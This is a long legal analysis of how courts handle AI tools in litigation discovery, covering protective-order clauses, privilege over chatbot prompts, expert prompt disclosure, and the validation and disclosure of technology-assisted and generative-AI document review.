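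Other people may have access to the stored text, including provider staff who check for abuse, the companies that host the provider's servers, and colleagues who share the customer's account. Lawyers often call a tool "closed" if its contract and settings limit this access and rule out using the text to train models for other customers. The documents still leave the law firm, so their protection depends on the contract and on the provider keeping to it. Arnold & Porter advises lawyers to read those terms before they upload a client's files, and to consider whether to tell the client, because their professional duty of confidentiality also applies.

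### Three court orders on confidential documents and AI

A protective order limits who may see the confidential documents the two sides exchange and how recipients may use them. Older orders rarely mention AI. Bush (2026), in *4 Emerging Approaches To AI Protective Order Language*, counts at least five federal district courts that issued or analysed AI clauses between 2025 and early 2026.

In Colorado, Archie Morgan sued V2X for discrimination after losing his job there. He had no lawyer and was using an AI tool he refused to name. V2X asked for the tool's name and a new clause in the protective order. In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, Magistrate Judge Dominguez Braswell (2026) rejected both sides' drafts of the clause. Morgan's draft would have allowed any "secure, closed-circuit" tool whose terms ruled out training and human review. The judge thought it dealt mainly with unauthorised access and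 too little with what AI providers themselves do with documents. V2X's draft seemed to follow the details of its own contracts with AI providers.

The judge's replacement clause lets people put confidential documents into an AI tool only if a contract bars the provider from storing or using them to train or improve its model, and from passing them to third parties except where the service can't work without doing so. Any such third party must accept equally strict duties. The contract must also let the user have the documents deleted on request, and the user must keep written proof of these terms. It isn't clear whether the clause bars all storage or only storage for training. Most chat services store conversations at least briefly, so the stricter reading would rule out nearly all of them.

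The judge acknowledged that even on the milder reading, the clause would exclude most free and cheap tools. It would burden people without lawyers, who may not be able to afford a business contract or may not be able to buy one at all. The judge therefore cautioned both sides against marking too many documents confidential. Morgan could still use a chatbot for work that did not involve confidential documents, but he had to name, within ten days, every AI platform on which he had used them. V2X needed to know where its documents had gone, and Morgan had not shown that naming the platforms would reveal his strategy.

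Five days earlier, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas had gone further in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Inc*. People living within three miles of a chemical plant were suing its past and present owners over emissions. The protective order already allowed only closed AI tools for confidential documents. The companies asked Magistrate Judge Angel Mitchell to extend this restriction to everything produced in discovery, and she agreed.

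Her main reason was that nobody can effectively retrieve a document from an open tool that has trained on it. The companies could not then recover a privileged memo they had produced by mistake without a confidential label, and nobody could meet the duty to delete documents when the case ended. She also cited European privacy law and security risks to the chemical industry. The privacy law covers two of the companies, whose employees had not given consent that met its standard. But it also allows personal data to be used on other grounds, so a lack of consent doesn't by itself make an upload unlawful.

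The residents objected that they could lawfully post the same non-confidential documents on a website, so an AI tool could do no greater harm. Mitchell answered that AI tools could gather and expose information on a much larger scale. This is not fully convincing, because a document copied from a website is just as hard to retrieve as one uploaded to an AI tool. The restriction makes more sense for a bulk upload of millions of pages that nobody has read than for a few pages that a lawyer has chosen to publish. Mitchell's last argument, which is stronger, is that companies might hand over less or black out more if they feared that every document they produced would go into an open tool.

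*Jeffries* settles the technical question less firmly than its wording suggests, because the companies filed no expert evidence and the residents never directly answered the claim that retrieval was impossible. The residents also didn't estimate how much more closed tools would cost them.

The most recent of the three orders deals with an AI agent on a litigant's own computer. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) describes how Alan Tillman, who was defending a trademark case against Airbnb without a lawyer, kept Airbnb's confidential files in a folder on his hard drive. He gave Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, access to the folder for work on the case, and he conceded that it had reviewed a confidential expert report. The protective order required anyone who "intends to submit" such material to an AI tool to certify in writing first that the material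 would be deleted at the end of the case, that unauthorised people would not have access to it, and that the environment was secure. Tillman had not certified any of this, and he argued that he had not needed to because "Nothing has been uploaded."

On 2 December 2026 the magistrate judge, Jennifer Wieland, ruled that giving the program access to the files counted as submitting them. This fits how such agents normally work. When an agent opens a file, the original stays on the drive, but the text goes to the provider's servers for the model to process. Tillman had suggested rewriting the clause to cover an AI program's "intentional selection, retrieval, indexing, or review" of local files. Wieland thought the change unnecessary and noted that the proposed wording would have covered his own conduct.

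Wieland barred Tillman from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material, ordered him to move the files to where his AI tools can't access them, and awarded Airbnb its reasonable expenses for the sanctions motion. She refused to ban AI from the whole case or to strike the court papers he had written with its help. The last of his deadlines is 31 December, and either side can still object to the district judge.

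Tillman had also told Airbnb that he could erase his own folder but could not certify how the provider's retention and backup systems worked. Few lawyers could certify that from personal knowledge either. Such a certificate is only as reliable as the provider's contract, so the written proof required in *Morgan* is the more practical safeguard.

| | Documents covered | Conditions for using an AI tool |
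|---|---|---|
| *Morgan* | Those marked confidential | A contract that bars training and unnecessary sharing and allows deletion, with written proof |
| *Jeffries* | Everything produced in discovery | Notice to the other side, a secure tool, no training except of a tool used only in the case, and deletion at the end |
| *Tillman* | Those marked confidential | A written certificate of deletion, restricted access and security, given before use |

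A California magistrate judge took a similar view of an agent's continuing access in *Capconvert v. Brown*, a trade-secrets case. According to Faegre Drinker's *Defendants' AI Agent's Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026), the judge found that a former employee and his new company had breached a restraining order by keeping AI agents running. Some of the agents still had access to the old employer's information or had been built with it. After *Tillman* and *Capconvert*, a lawyer who receives confidential documents should check which folders any agent on the office computers can open before saving the documents there.

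Judges don't always agree to add AI terms to a protective order. In *Litton v. Roblox*, a California magistrate judge refused to add them to the court's model order because his standing order already covered AI tools, according to eDiscovery Today's *Changes from the Model Protective Order to Address AI Rejected by Court* (2026).

In Australia, the Supreme Court of New South Wales set one rule for all its cases. Its practice note on generative AI, SC Gen 23, in the version that took effect on 3 February 2025, covers material under a suppression order and material that a party obtained through the court's powers of compulsion, including subpoenaed documents. Nobody may enter this material into a generative AI program unless the person running the case is satisfied that it will stay in a controlled environment under confidentiality restrictions, be used only for that case, and not be used to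 train a model. The range of documents is closer to *Jeffries* than to *Morgan* because it doesn't depend on a confidential label. The conditions resemble those in *Morgan*, but the person running the case judges whether they are met and doesn't have to notify the other side or give it a certificate.

### Demands for a litigant's prompts

A litigant who discusses a case with a chatbot creates a written record of questions, doubts and plans that the other side would want to read. On 10 February 2026, two federal courts ruled on such records and reached opposite results.

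Prosecutors in New York were investigating Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After he received a grand jury subpoena, he used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to write reports on his possible defence. His lawyers had not told him to do this, but he later shared the reports with them. FBI agents with a search warrant seized about 31 of these documents from his home, and he claimed that they were privileged and work product.

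In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) rejected both claims. In his view, the fact that Claude is not a lawyer was enough to defeat the privilege claim. The exchanges were also not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy at the time allowed the company to collect what users typed, train on it and disclose it to third parties, including regulators. Rakoff found the purpose of the exchanges a closer question. Heppner's lawyers argued that he wrote the reports to talk to them. But they had not directed him to use Claude, so Rakoff asked whether he had sought legal advice from Claude itself, which disclaims giving any. Sending the reports to his lawyers afterwards could not make them privileged.

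The work-product claim failed because the lawyers had neither written nor requested the reports, and the reports did not reflect the lawyers' strategy when Heppner created them, though they influenced it later. Rakoff left open the possibility of a different result if a lawyer directs the client to use the tool. Claude might then arguably resemble an accountant or other professional whose work for a lawyer can be privileged.

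Rakoff's main holding in *Heppner* was that the exchanges with Claude were never protected. He raised waiver, meaning the loss of a protection that once existed, in a footnote about information that Heppner had received from his lawyers and then typed into Claude. A client who pastes a lawyer's advice into a chatbot and asks for a simpler version therefore risks losing protection for that advice. Some lawyers describe the whole case as one about waiver, and the Northern District of New York Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor*, which defends the ruling, summarises it that way.

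A jury convicted Heppner on 7 May 2026 of securities fraud, wire fraud, conspiracy and making false statements to auditors, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *US v. Heppner, 25 Cr. 503* (2025). The court later set his sentencing for 21 October.

Sohyon Warner, the plaintiff in the Michigan case about the investigation reports, had no lawyer and used ChatGPT to prepare her case. Her former employer demanded everything about her use of AI. Patti refused because the employer had asked after the discovery deadline, and gave further reasons in case that one was wrong. The civil rules protect material prepared for litigation, whether by a party or a lawyer. Warner had not lost this protection by using ChatGPT, because it is lost only when someone discloses the material to an opponent or in a way likely to reach one. Patti added that AI programs are "tools, not persons". Evidence that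 Warner had uploaded the employer's confidential documents might have given it a better reason to ask, but it had none.

*Morgan* followed *Warner* and tried to distinguish *Heppner*. Heppner faced criminal charges, so the civil rule did not apply to him. He had also acted apart from his lawyers, whereas a person without a lawyer is both client and advocate. Dominguez Braswell also doubted that a provider's access to a conversation ends all expectation of privacy, since Google stores millions of people's emails and nobody concludes that those people have given up their confidentiality.

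The conflict remains despite the distinction between criminal and civil cases, because Rakoff disagreed with an earlier civil decision that protected work a party had done without a lawyer's direction. Suppose the pump maker's manager, without telling the company's lawyers, asks a chatbot how bad the engineer's email looks. The wording of the civil rule favours protection, because the manager wrote the prompt for the company in anticipation of a lawsuit. A judge who followed Rakoff would point out that no lawyer asked for it. The company can avoid the argument if its lawyers tell employees not to discuss the case with chatbots, or direct any such work themselves on a service whose terms protect confidentiality.

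### Prompts written for an expert

Expert witnesses have less protection because the other side is entitled to test how they reached their opinions. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell*, an environmental group is suing over a fuel terminal in New Haven, Connecticut. Its expert, the historian of science Naomi Oreskes, testified that she had used "AI as a sieve". Her research assistant, the computational scientist Alexander Kaurov, ran Shell's documents through OpenAI's GPT-4o to find the ones she should read. The law firm Dechert notes that they reached the model through a private server on Microsoft's Azure service.

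In May 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the group to hand over the prompts Oreskes and her team had used in producing the report. Dechert believes this was the first federal decision to require an expert to disclose AI prompts. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports that the magistrate judge treated the prompts as part of the expert's method. In November 2026 District Judge Vernon Oliver upheld the order and added that the prompts used to select her reading were also part of the basis for her opinions, which an expert's report must disclose.

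In the pump case, suppose the factory owner's expert reads 300 emails and concludes that the company always knew the seals were weak. If the prompt was "find documents about seal temperature", the 300 may be a fair selection. If it was "find documents showing that the company hid the defect", the model may have left out every email about tests the seals passed. The pump maker can't tell which prompt was used from the expert's report or the emails.

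The private server did not affect this result because the dispute was about how an expert had chosen her evidence, not whether Shell's documents stayed confidential. The parties' 2024 agreement on which expert materials to exchange did not help the group either, since it did not mention AI.

The group must comply by 18 December 2026 but may be unable to do so fully. It told Shell in August 2025 that nobody had stored the experimental prompts, and Minerva26 notes that no complete record exists. An expert who uses AI to select documents should therefore save every prompt, including the failed ones, along with the model version and the list of documents it returned.

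| | Who wrote the prompts | Could the other side see them? | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Heppner* | A defendant with lawyers, acting on his own | Yes | No lawyer had directed the work |
| *Warner* | A plaintiff representing herself | No | The civil rule protects a party's own preparation |
| *Conservation Law Foundation* | An expert witness's team | Yes | The prompts chose the evidence behind her opinion |

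None of these cases involved a lawyer's own prompts, which have the strongest claim to protection because they can reveal how the lawyer sees the case. That claim does not cover every fact about a party's use of AI. Morgan had to name his tool even though his prompts were protected. In Disney, Universal and Warner Bros.' copyright lawsuit against the image generator Midjourney, a California magistrate judge ordered the studios to produce some data on their use of AI. The judge refused Midjourney's wider requests as irrelevant or as seeking work product, according to Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*. It is less clear whether the instructions that lawyers write for a document review are protected, because they determine which documents the other side receives. Some parties agree to disclose them.

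## Telling the other side how the review was done, and challenging it

The factory owner's lawyers have received the pump maker's documents and want to know how it chose them. In the United States, what they can find out depends mostly on what the two sides agreed before the review began. Judges decided years ago that a company may use software to sort its documents, but they still disagree about how much it must reveal about the results.

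### How courts came to accept TAR

Much of the American law comes from three opinions by Andrew Peck, then a federal magistrate judge in New York. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), he became the first judge to approve TAR. In *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, Peck (2026) summarises his holding that lawyers may use TAR in suitable cases with large volumes of documents, provided their process is reasonable and proportionate and includes quality checks. Many lawyers had doubted that courts would accept the method. Peck wrote in the opinion that they no longer had to worry about being the "guinea pig", as Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026) recall in *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*.

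*Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech* (Guha, Henderson and Zambrano, 2022) reports that both sides in that case reviewed the candidate training documents, whether responsive or not, and agreed on a batch to use.

In *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015), Peck called it by then "black letter law" that courts would let a producing party use TAR. He did not settle how much that party had to reveal. He wrote that decisions were split where the two sides had not agreed to be open (quoted in Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, *When the AI Is the Reviewer*, 2026).

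In *Hyles v. New York City* (2016), the parties disputed whether the court could force the city to use TAR. Peck thought TAR was generally cheaper, more efficient and better than keyword searching, but he held that the court could not force the city to use it, because the producing party is entitled to choose its own method. But in *Winfield v. City of New York*, a housing discrimination case, the court directed the city to use TAR to speed up discovery after the plaintiffs had complained about its pace for two years. The plaintiffs then complained that the city had trained the software badly.

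The High Court in England first approved TAR in *Pyrrho Investments v MWB Property* (2016). One company's backup tapes held 17.6 million documents, or 3.1 million after software removed the duplicates. Both sides wanted to use TAR, and the court listed ten reasons for allowing it and none against. It had no evidence that TAR was less accurate than human review, and it expected software applying one senior lawyer's judgment to be more consistent than many junior reviewers each applying their own. The court added that other cases would depend on their own circumstances. Later that year, in *Brown v BCA Trading*, the High Court ordered the use of TAR even though the parties disagreed about it (Mills, *The Use of AI in Disclosure*).

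### Schulte: what a court refused to order

*Schulte v. LinkedIn* tested how these principles apply to a language model. LinkedIn's Premium subscribers accuse the company of monopolising professional networking and overcharging them. The case already had an ESI protocol, which is an agreement or court order on how the parties search, review and hand over electronically stored information. This protocol required a party to disclose whether it intended to use TAR to filter out non-responsive documents.

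On 15 May 2026, LinkedIn disclosed its 25 search strings and its plan to use Relativity's aiR on the documents they found. The plaintiffs asked for more detail eight days later. LinkedIn then explained that aiR would make the final decisions on responsiveness and that people would check samples. The plaintiffs asked the court to:

1. stop LinkedIn from narrowing the collection with search strings before aiR reviewed it
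2. make LinkedIn run aiR on all the files of the 19 employees whose records it was searching
3. make LinkedIn disclose its elusion estimates, its error rate and the number of people checking aiR's predictions.

Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused all three in an order signed on 30 June. eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied* quotes her reasons at length. The plaintiffs argued that the search strings "artificially" shrank the collection, but they did not show that any string was too narrow, and they had not objected when LinkedIn disclosed the list. Two employees' files alone came to about 800 gigabytes, so running aiR on everything would have meant processing several terabytes. Beeler told both sides to discuss the search strings within 21 days and said the plaintiffs could return to court if the sides could not agree on changes.

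Beeler treated the third request as discovery on discovery, meaning a demand for information about how the other side searched rather than about the facts in dispute. Courts disfavour such demands because the answers rarely bear on who should win and rarely justify the expense. To get answers, a party must show a specific deficiency in the production. The plaintiffs pointed only to the number of documents aiR would review, 204,444, and Beeler ruled that this was not enough. She also found that LinkedIn had told the plaintiffs more than the protocol required, because aiR was "a form of Technology Assisted Review" and LinkedIn had disclosed that it would use it.

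None of the three requests challenged LinkedIn's use of aiR to make the final decisions on responsiveness. Peck calls *Schulte* the first federal decision to accept generative AI in that role, but acknowledges that nobody contested that use. The order is therefore weak authority on the point. It also does not bind other courts, and a judge who heard evidence about aiR's mistakes could rule differently.

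### Cerebras: what two parties agreed to disclose

A week later, on 7 July, Robert Illman, another magistrate judge in the same district, entered an order in *James v. Cerebras Systems* that required much more openness, on terms the parties had negotiated themselves. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* sets out the main terms, and Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) adds those on combining filters.

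| | *Schulte* | *Cerebras* |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | LinkedIn disclosed that it was using aiR | Each party discloses the identity, version and hosting environment of every model |
| Filtering before the AI review | LinkedIn disclosed its search strings, and the judge refused to ban them | Each party discloses all filtering. If it combines search terms with AI, the two sides compare results with and without the search terms, and the requesting party may sample what the filters excluded |
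| Instructions to the model | Not among the plaintiffs' requests | Each party discloses all prompts, and shows any later change in redline within three business days |
| Files the AI can't process | Not among the plaintiffs' requests | Each party lists the excluded types and says how it will review them |
| Elusion | The judge refused to order disclosure | Each party samples the documents the AI excluded, and expects elusion of no more than 3% |

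Twigger writes in *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review* that the parties must also document their workflows and have people confirm privilege decisions.

The 3% figure offers less protection than it appears to, because elusion can stay that low even when recall is poor. The provisions on combined filters are more useful because they let the requesting party look for responsive documents that the search terms removed before the model received them. The *Schulte* plaintiffs were worried about losing documents in this way.

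In both cases, the duty to disclose came from the protocol. Beeler interpreted a clause that the parties had negotiated in 2023, when few lawyers were thinking about AI review, and Illman approved a clause that the parties had written for AI review. This makes the two orders easier to reconcile than Minerva26 suggests, which sees them as a split over whether generative AI review is a form of TAR or needs its own rules.

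A party that fails to negotiate for this information can sometimes still get it later by asking a judge, though Minerva26 concludes that it cannot. On 2 July, between the two orders, a third magistrate judge in the district, Thomas Hixson, ordered Uber to give the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) 300 of the documents that Uber's reviewers had marked non-responsive when they trained its TAR software, although no agreement required Uber to share them.

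### Gormsen: the producer chooses but keeps a record

In *Gormsen v Meta*, the party requesting documents wanted generative AI used in the review, and the party producing them did not. Liza Lovdahl Gormsen is suing Meta on behalf of an estimated 46.6 million British Facebook users over its use of their data. When Meta objected that many of her document requests were disproportionate, she answered that aiR, a generative AI tool, could make the review much cheaper. Under her expert's plan, people would read every document the tool marked relevant, some of the borderline ones and a sample of the rest.

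Meta preferred Relativity Active Learning, the older classifier. Its expert said that aiR could process only about 250,000 documents per run, so Meta would have to split the collection into several projects. Meta's lawyer called a review led by generative AI "experimental" and knew of no English case in which it had replaced the people who first read the documents.

In *Dr Liza Lovdahl Gormsen v Meta Platforms, Inc. and Others* (2025), the Competition Appeal Tribunal found Meta's plan workable but would not require any particular tool. It disagreed that AI was experimental when used to assist human reviewers, though it shared some of Meta's doubts about using aiR on so large a collection. It accepted that cheaper review can make a wider search proportionate, but not that this answers every objection about cost, because AI can't review some documents and people still have to do much of the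 work. The ruling therefore doesn't endorse LinkedIn's arrangement, in which people don't read most of the documents at the responsiveness stage. It also doesn't bind the High Court.

The tribunal was more demanding about records. It required Meta's law firm to put one solicitor in charge of the whole exercise, preferably someone outside the team arguing the case, who could resist pressure to hold documents back. Reviewers should keep logs of what they have read, what seems to be missing and why they took or skipped a step. The firm should write a protocol for the review and be ready to hand it over if the tribunal asks. At the end, the solicitor and someone from Meta must sign a statement verifying the disclosure.

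This is a sensible middle course between *Schulte* and *Cerebras*. If Gormsen later finds a gap, the tribunal can examine the logs that Meta's lawyers kept at the time instead of relying on their memories. But she doesn't receive the logs, so they won't help her find the gap.

### Should the producer have to share its numbers?

American courts have disagreed about whether a party must disclose how it reviewed its documents. Guha and colleagues cite decisions that required a producing party to disclose its software, its methods and even its training documents. Other judges presume that the process was adequate until the challenger identifies a specific problem. They often rely on a principle from the Sedona Conference, an institute of judges, lawyers and academics, that the producing party is best placed to choose how to search its own records.

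Producing parties say that disclosure would expose their lawyers' thinking, which the work-product rule protects. This argument is strongest for the instructions that lawyers write for a language model, and courts have not settled whether they are protected when no agreement covers them. Berman and colleagues compare these instructions to the guidance lawyers write for human reviewers, which the other side generally can't see. A draft that tells the model to look for a weakness in the pump maker's defence would reveal strategy, but a sentence defining "the blue unit" would reveal very little.

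The argument that disclosure would reveal the lawyers' thinking is weaker for documents that reviewers rejected. eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026) reports Hixson's reasoning in the Uber case that if handing over rejected documents would reveal the lawyers' thinking, so would handing over accepted ones, and no party would ever have to produce anything. His reasoning is persuasive for a random sample, but it would be less so if a lawyer had picked each training document to illustrate a point about the case, because the selection could then show what the lawyer considered important.

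It is weaker still for elusion and recall. The factory owner could learn from a recall estimate of 81% that the pump maker missed about a fifth of the responsive documents, but not how its lawyers plan to defend the case.

Cost is a poor reason for withholding the results of checks already done on the review. A careful lawyer needs some evidence that the review worked before signing the response, and passing on the figures takes minutes. Creating them is more expensive, since the blind check in the *Broiler Chicken* case, for example, requires a lawyer to judge 3,000 documents. That would take about 97 hours at the pace of the contract reviewers in the Redgrave study, which is reasonable in a case with terabytes of data but hard to justify in a dispute over $50,000.

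Producing parties' better argument is that disclosure can lead to satellite litigation, meaning disputes about the search that distract from the case. Once the factory owner's lawyers have a recall estimate, they can argue about who judged the sample, whether the interval is too wide and why the target wasn't higher. Guha and colleagues report complaints from defence lawyers that plaintiffs use demands for transparency to drive up costs. The *Cerebras* terms could also raise costs if the parties fight over every redlined prompt.

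But saying nothing can also lead to litigation, as *Schulte* shows, and so can negotiating the terms of disclosure. In the *Joint Progress Report* (2026), the parties to a Massachusetts federal case told the judge in July that they still had issues to resolve in three proposed discovery protocols, one of them just for TAR. A short list of figures that both sides agree to exchange would probably cause fewer disputes than silence or a duty to disclose everything.

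Requesting parties object that the test in *Schulte* is circular, because they must show a specific gap before they can see the error rates that would reveal it. ComplexDiscovery points out that only the producing party has the data needed to measure elusion.

The objection is right about the tool's mistakes but not about every part of the search. The *Schulte* plaintiffs had LinkedIn's 25 search strings for weeks. Without seeing any withheld documents, they could have named a product nickname or a project that the strings would miss. They lost the first two requests because they attacked the use of search strings in general and offered no evidence about LinkedIn's. Requesting parties can also draw on their own emails, documents from other companies and the chance to question witnesses.

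These sources work best for documents that someone outside the company has seen. They are least likely to reveal an internal email that nobody answered or forwarded, which may be the most damaging document in the case. The better rule would therefore require large producing parties to share a recall estimate and explain how they made it, even if the requesting party hasn't first shown a gap in the production. Prompts and training documents could stay private until the requesting party had some evidence of a problem.

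### How a producer could tilt a review

Parties concealed documents in discovery long before TAR existed. In a patent case against Broadcom, Qualcomm denied taking part in a group that set an industry standard. At trial, Broadcom showed that Qualcomm had not produced 21 emails sent from the group's mailing list to a Qualcomm employee. Later searches found thousands more relevant documents. Qualcomm had not used TAR, but Guha and colleagues use the case to work out how someone could have used it to hide those emails. They describe worst cases, as security researchers do, and accept that lawyers may not be using the more sophisticated techniques.

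A lawyer could start with the training documents. If the examples of non-responsive documents include many emails from unrelated mailing lists, the classifier may learn that mailing-list emails are irrelevant and give low scores to the 21 that matter. Someone could get the same result from a random training set by first filling the collection with copies of irrelevant mailing-list emails, because the sample would then contain many of them.

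Continuous active learning (CAL) is probably harder to skew this way, because reviewers keep correcting the ranking, but the evidence conflicts. In *Rio Tinto*, the court treated the first training documents as much less important in CAL, whereas an experiment cited by Guha and colleagues found that they had a real effect. Reviewers may stop before their corrections have fixed the ranking. If the first examples are all formal test reports, informal emails about the seals may rank so low that the yield falls and the review ends before anyone reads them.

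A party could also hide evidence when preparing the text. Some classifiers keep only the 20,000 most common words and replace the rest with a single "unknown" marker. If the mailing list's name is not among those words, the classifier can't use it. Guha and colleagues also show an email image saved at such low quality that the text-recognition software dropped a whole line. When a few pixels were also altered, almost every mention of the mailing list disappeared. Both faults can happen by accident, so it would be hard to prove they were deliberate.

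When one classifier covers several requests, its overall recall can hide low recall on one of them. Suppose 3,800 of the pump maker's 4,000 responsive documents concern seal failures, and 200 concern what the company told its customers. A classifier that finds 88% of the first group and 20% of the second has an overall recall of 85%. From that figure alone, the factory owner could not tell that the review had missed 160 of the 200 documents in the second group. Reporting recall separately for each request would show this.

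Large companies that are often sued can also test different tools on documents from their old cases, learn where each one fails, and choose the one whose failures suit them. Their opponents rarely have a comparable collection of documents.

Using a language model without training examples removes some of these opportunities but creates others. An instruction to select documents that "report a failure of the Model 40 seals" could exclude the engineer's email, which says that the seals are softening but not that any have failed. The lawyers could also count borderline documents as non-responsive. If they then judge the validation sample by the same narrow definition, measured recall will be misleadingly high.

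The same weakness affects any review in which the producing side decides what counts as responsive, so the FTC's request for rejected documents was more useful than its request that the court raise Uber's recall target from 75% to 85%. The FTC suspected that Uber's reviewers were defining responsiveness too narrowly, since they accepted only about 10% of the documents. A sample of rejected documents lets the FTC test that definition, whereas a higher target would have produced more documents of the kind they already accepted.

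Several things limit a producing party's ability to hide evidence. Deliberate concealment can bring court sanctions and professional discipline, and Rule 26(g), which governs the lawyer's signature, also applies to careless searches. Witnesses can mention missing documents, and copies may exist elsewhere. Guha and colleagues conclude that abuse is possible but more limited than people fear, and that most attempts would hide only part of the evidence. They are less confident that abuse could be proved, because an honest mistake can look the same as a deliberate one.

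A blind random sample of the whole collection is the best technical safeguard. It can catch a badly trained classifier, a poor cut-off or a missing word, even if nobody knows which one caused the problem. For doctored or badly scanned files, the person judging the sample must look at the original page, because the extracted text may lack the relevant line. Guha and colleagues think the other side probably doesn't need to see the rejected training documents if the measurements are good and the software is sound. That seems right for software faults, but not for a narrow definition of responsiveness, because a sample judged only by the producing side would not reveal it.

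### Terms worth putting in the protocol

The parties should settle these matters before the review starts, while each side still needs the other's agreement. A clause that mentions only TAR may already cover language models. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) predicts that protocol requirements for TAR will also apply to generative AI. But the factory owner would learn nothing from a duty to disclose the training set if the tool has none, so the protocol should deal with language models separately.

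The most useful terms for the pump case would be:

| Term | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Each side names its tool and model version, and gives notice of any change | An update partway through could sort later documents differently |
| Each side discloses its search terms and the number of documents each one finds, and tests a sample of what they exclude | Search terms can remove responsive documents before the tool receives them |
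| Each side lists the files its tool can't process and says who will read them | Photographs, long reports and failed files can drop out unnoticed |
| The two sides agree on a written definition of what is responsive to each request | A narrow definition can make a poor review score well |
| A lawyer judges a blind sample from the whole collection, and reports recall with its interval for each request | A good overall figure can hide a failure on one subject |
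| The protocol says what happens if the result is poor, and who decides disputes | A target with no consequence leads back to the judge |
| Each side keeps its prompts, results and validation records until the case ends | A judge can't examine records that nobody saved |

An agreed definition of responsiveness could avoid much of the argument about prompts. If both sides accept that complaints about leaks are responsive, the factory owner has less need to see how the pump maker's lawyers worded that instruction to the model. A producing party that discloses more, as the producing parties in *Cerebras* did, should state in the protocol that it isn't waiving protection for its other work product.

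The protocol should also limit who may see the figures and what they may use them for. ComplexDiscovery reports that the software company Servient advises that parties who agree on AI terms early keep more control over the confidentiality of their metrics.

### Signs of a gap

Without such terms, the factory owner's lawyers need evidence that something specific is missing. ComplexDiscovery suggests comparing the production with other sources and keeping track of absent people and broken email threads. In the pump case, they might find that:

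- the manager's reply is in the production but the engineer's message is not
- the factory owner's own files contain complaints it sent to the pump maker, and the production lacks them
- an employee who wrote 200 emails a month produced none for June 2023, when the seals were failing
- a witness describes a test report that nobody has produced
- the production contains many documents on seal design and almost none on what the company told customers
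- internal emails use a nickname that is not in the search terms.

The complaints are especially useful because the factory owner knows they exist and what they say. If the owner sent 40 and only 22 are in the production, the pump maker must explain the other 18. Overall recall may be higher or lower than the 55% found here, because a customer's complaints may be easier or harder to find than internal emails.

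The size of a production is weak evidence of how well the review was done. Families of the Sandy Hook school shooting victims, who sued the gun maker Remington, complained that it had produced more than 18,000 random cartoons and 15,000 pictures of people go-karting and socialising. The *Schulte* plaintiffs found that a small production also proves little. In the Uber case, the FTC estimated that Uber would produce only about 72,000 documents in total and called that shockingly low. Uber answered that the estimate left out Slack messages and that the total would be nearer 156,000.

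Some gaps have innocent causes. The engineer's message might be privileged, or an automatic system might have deleted it before anyone expected a lawsuit. The factory owner's lawyers should therefore list the missing items and ask about each one before filing a motion. If the pump maker can't explain them, the list becomes the specific showing that *Schulte* requires. The owner's lawyers should also raise problems early. Hixson refused to raise Uber's recall target partly because the deadline for producing the documents was 11 days away.

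### What a judge can order

A judge who suspects a problem can act without opening the whole review to the other side. The mildest step is to send the lawyers back to discuss a particular fault, as Beeler did with the search strings. A judge can also order a written description of the process. In a case against New York City's public hospitals, a court said that a party using CAL should explain how it collected the documents, which software it used, how the review worked and how it would validate the results.

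The other side can check a sample of rejected documents for itself. Hixson took his sample size of 300 from *Winfield*, where the judge had examined the city's process in private, disagreed with the plaintiffs' criticisms, and still ordered the city to give them a sample of that size. Hixson drew his sample from the first training documents partly because Uber could produce them within eight days, without waiting for the review to finish.

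Checking even 300 of the rejected documents can help the judge more than further argument about whether 10% is too low. Suppose the reviewers accepted 10% of the documents, and 15 of the 300 rejected ones turn out to be responsive. That is an error rate of only 5% among the rejected documents, but it would mean the reviewers had missed about 31% of the responsive ones. If none of the 300 were responsive, the FTC could be fairly confident that the reviewers had missed less than a tenth.

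The producing party considers the documents in such a sample irrelevant, and they may contain sensitive business information, so the judge can allow only the other side's lawyers to see them. Other courts have given the requesting party more access. Guha and colleagues cite a case over the blood-pressure drug valsartan in which the requesting party could examine 5,000 non-responsive documents. If the documents are too sensitive to share, a judge or a neutral expert can examine them instead.

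If the check confirms a fault, the remedy should match it. If the search left out a nickname, the party that ran it should search again. If a definition was too narrow, that party should correct the labels and retrain the software. If the review failed on only one subject, only that subject needs further review. Hixson wrote that he could order Uber to retrain its software if the sample showed that it had been trained badly. With a language model, the party would instead correct the instruction and run the affected documents again, which may cost less than the two sides have already spent on lawyers to argue about the fault.

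## What the lawyer who signs must check

When the pump maker hands over its documents, one of its lawyers signs a certification that the response was made after a reasonable inquiry. If a language model sorted the 200,000 documents, most of them may never have been read by a person, so the lawyer needs other grounds for signing.

Even before AI tools, lawyers who signed in large cases rarely read most of the documents themselves. They relied on temporary lawyers whom they had briefed and spot-checked. ComplexDiscovery argues that when no person reads most of a collection, the reasonable inquiry shifts to the design of the instructions, the sampling and the validation records.

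### What a reasonable inquiry covers

Before signing, the pump maker's lawyer should be able to answer these questions:

- Which mailboxes and systems did the documents come from, and what did search terms or date limits remove before the model ran?
- Does the instruction to the model match what the company agreed to produce?
- Which files could the model not process, and who read them?
- Who judged the validation sample, and could they see the model's answers?
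- Is the number of responsive documents close to what the lawyers expected, and if not, why?

The lawyer can't check most of these points from the tool's dashboard. Cameron argues that a number the tool reports about its own work does not satisfy Rule 26(g) or the equivalent English rules. A New Jersey federal court noted in *In re Insulin Pricing Litigation* (2025) that courts have required some openness and validation for technology-assisted review partly because of the duty under Rule 26(g) to make a reasonable inquiry.

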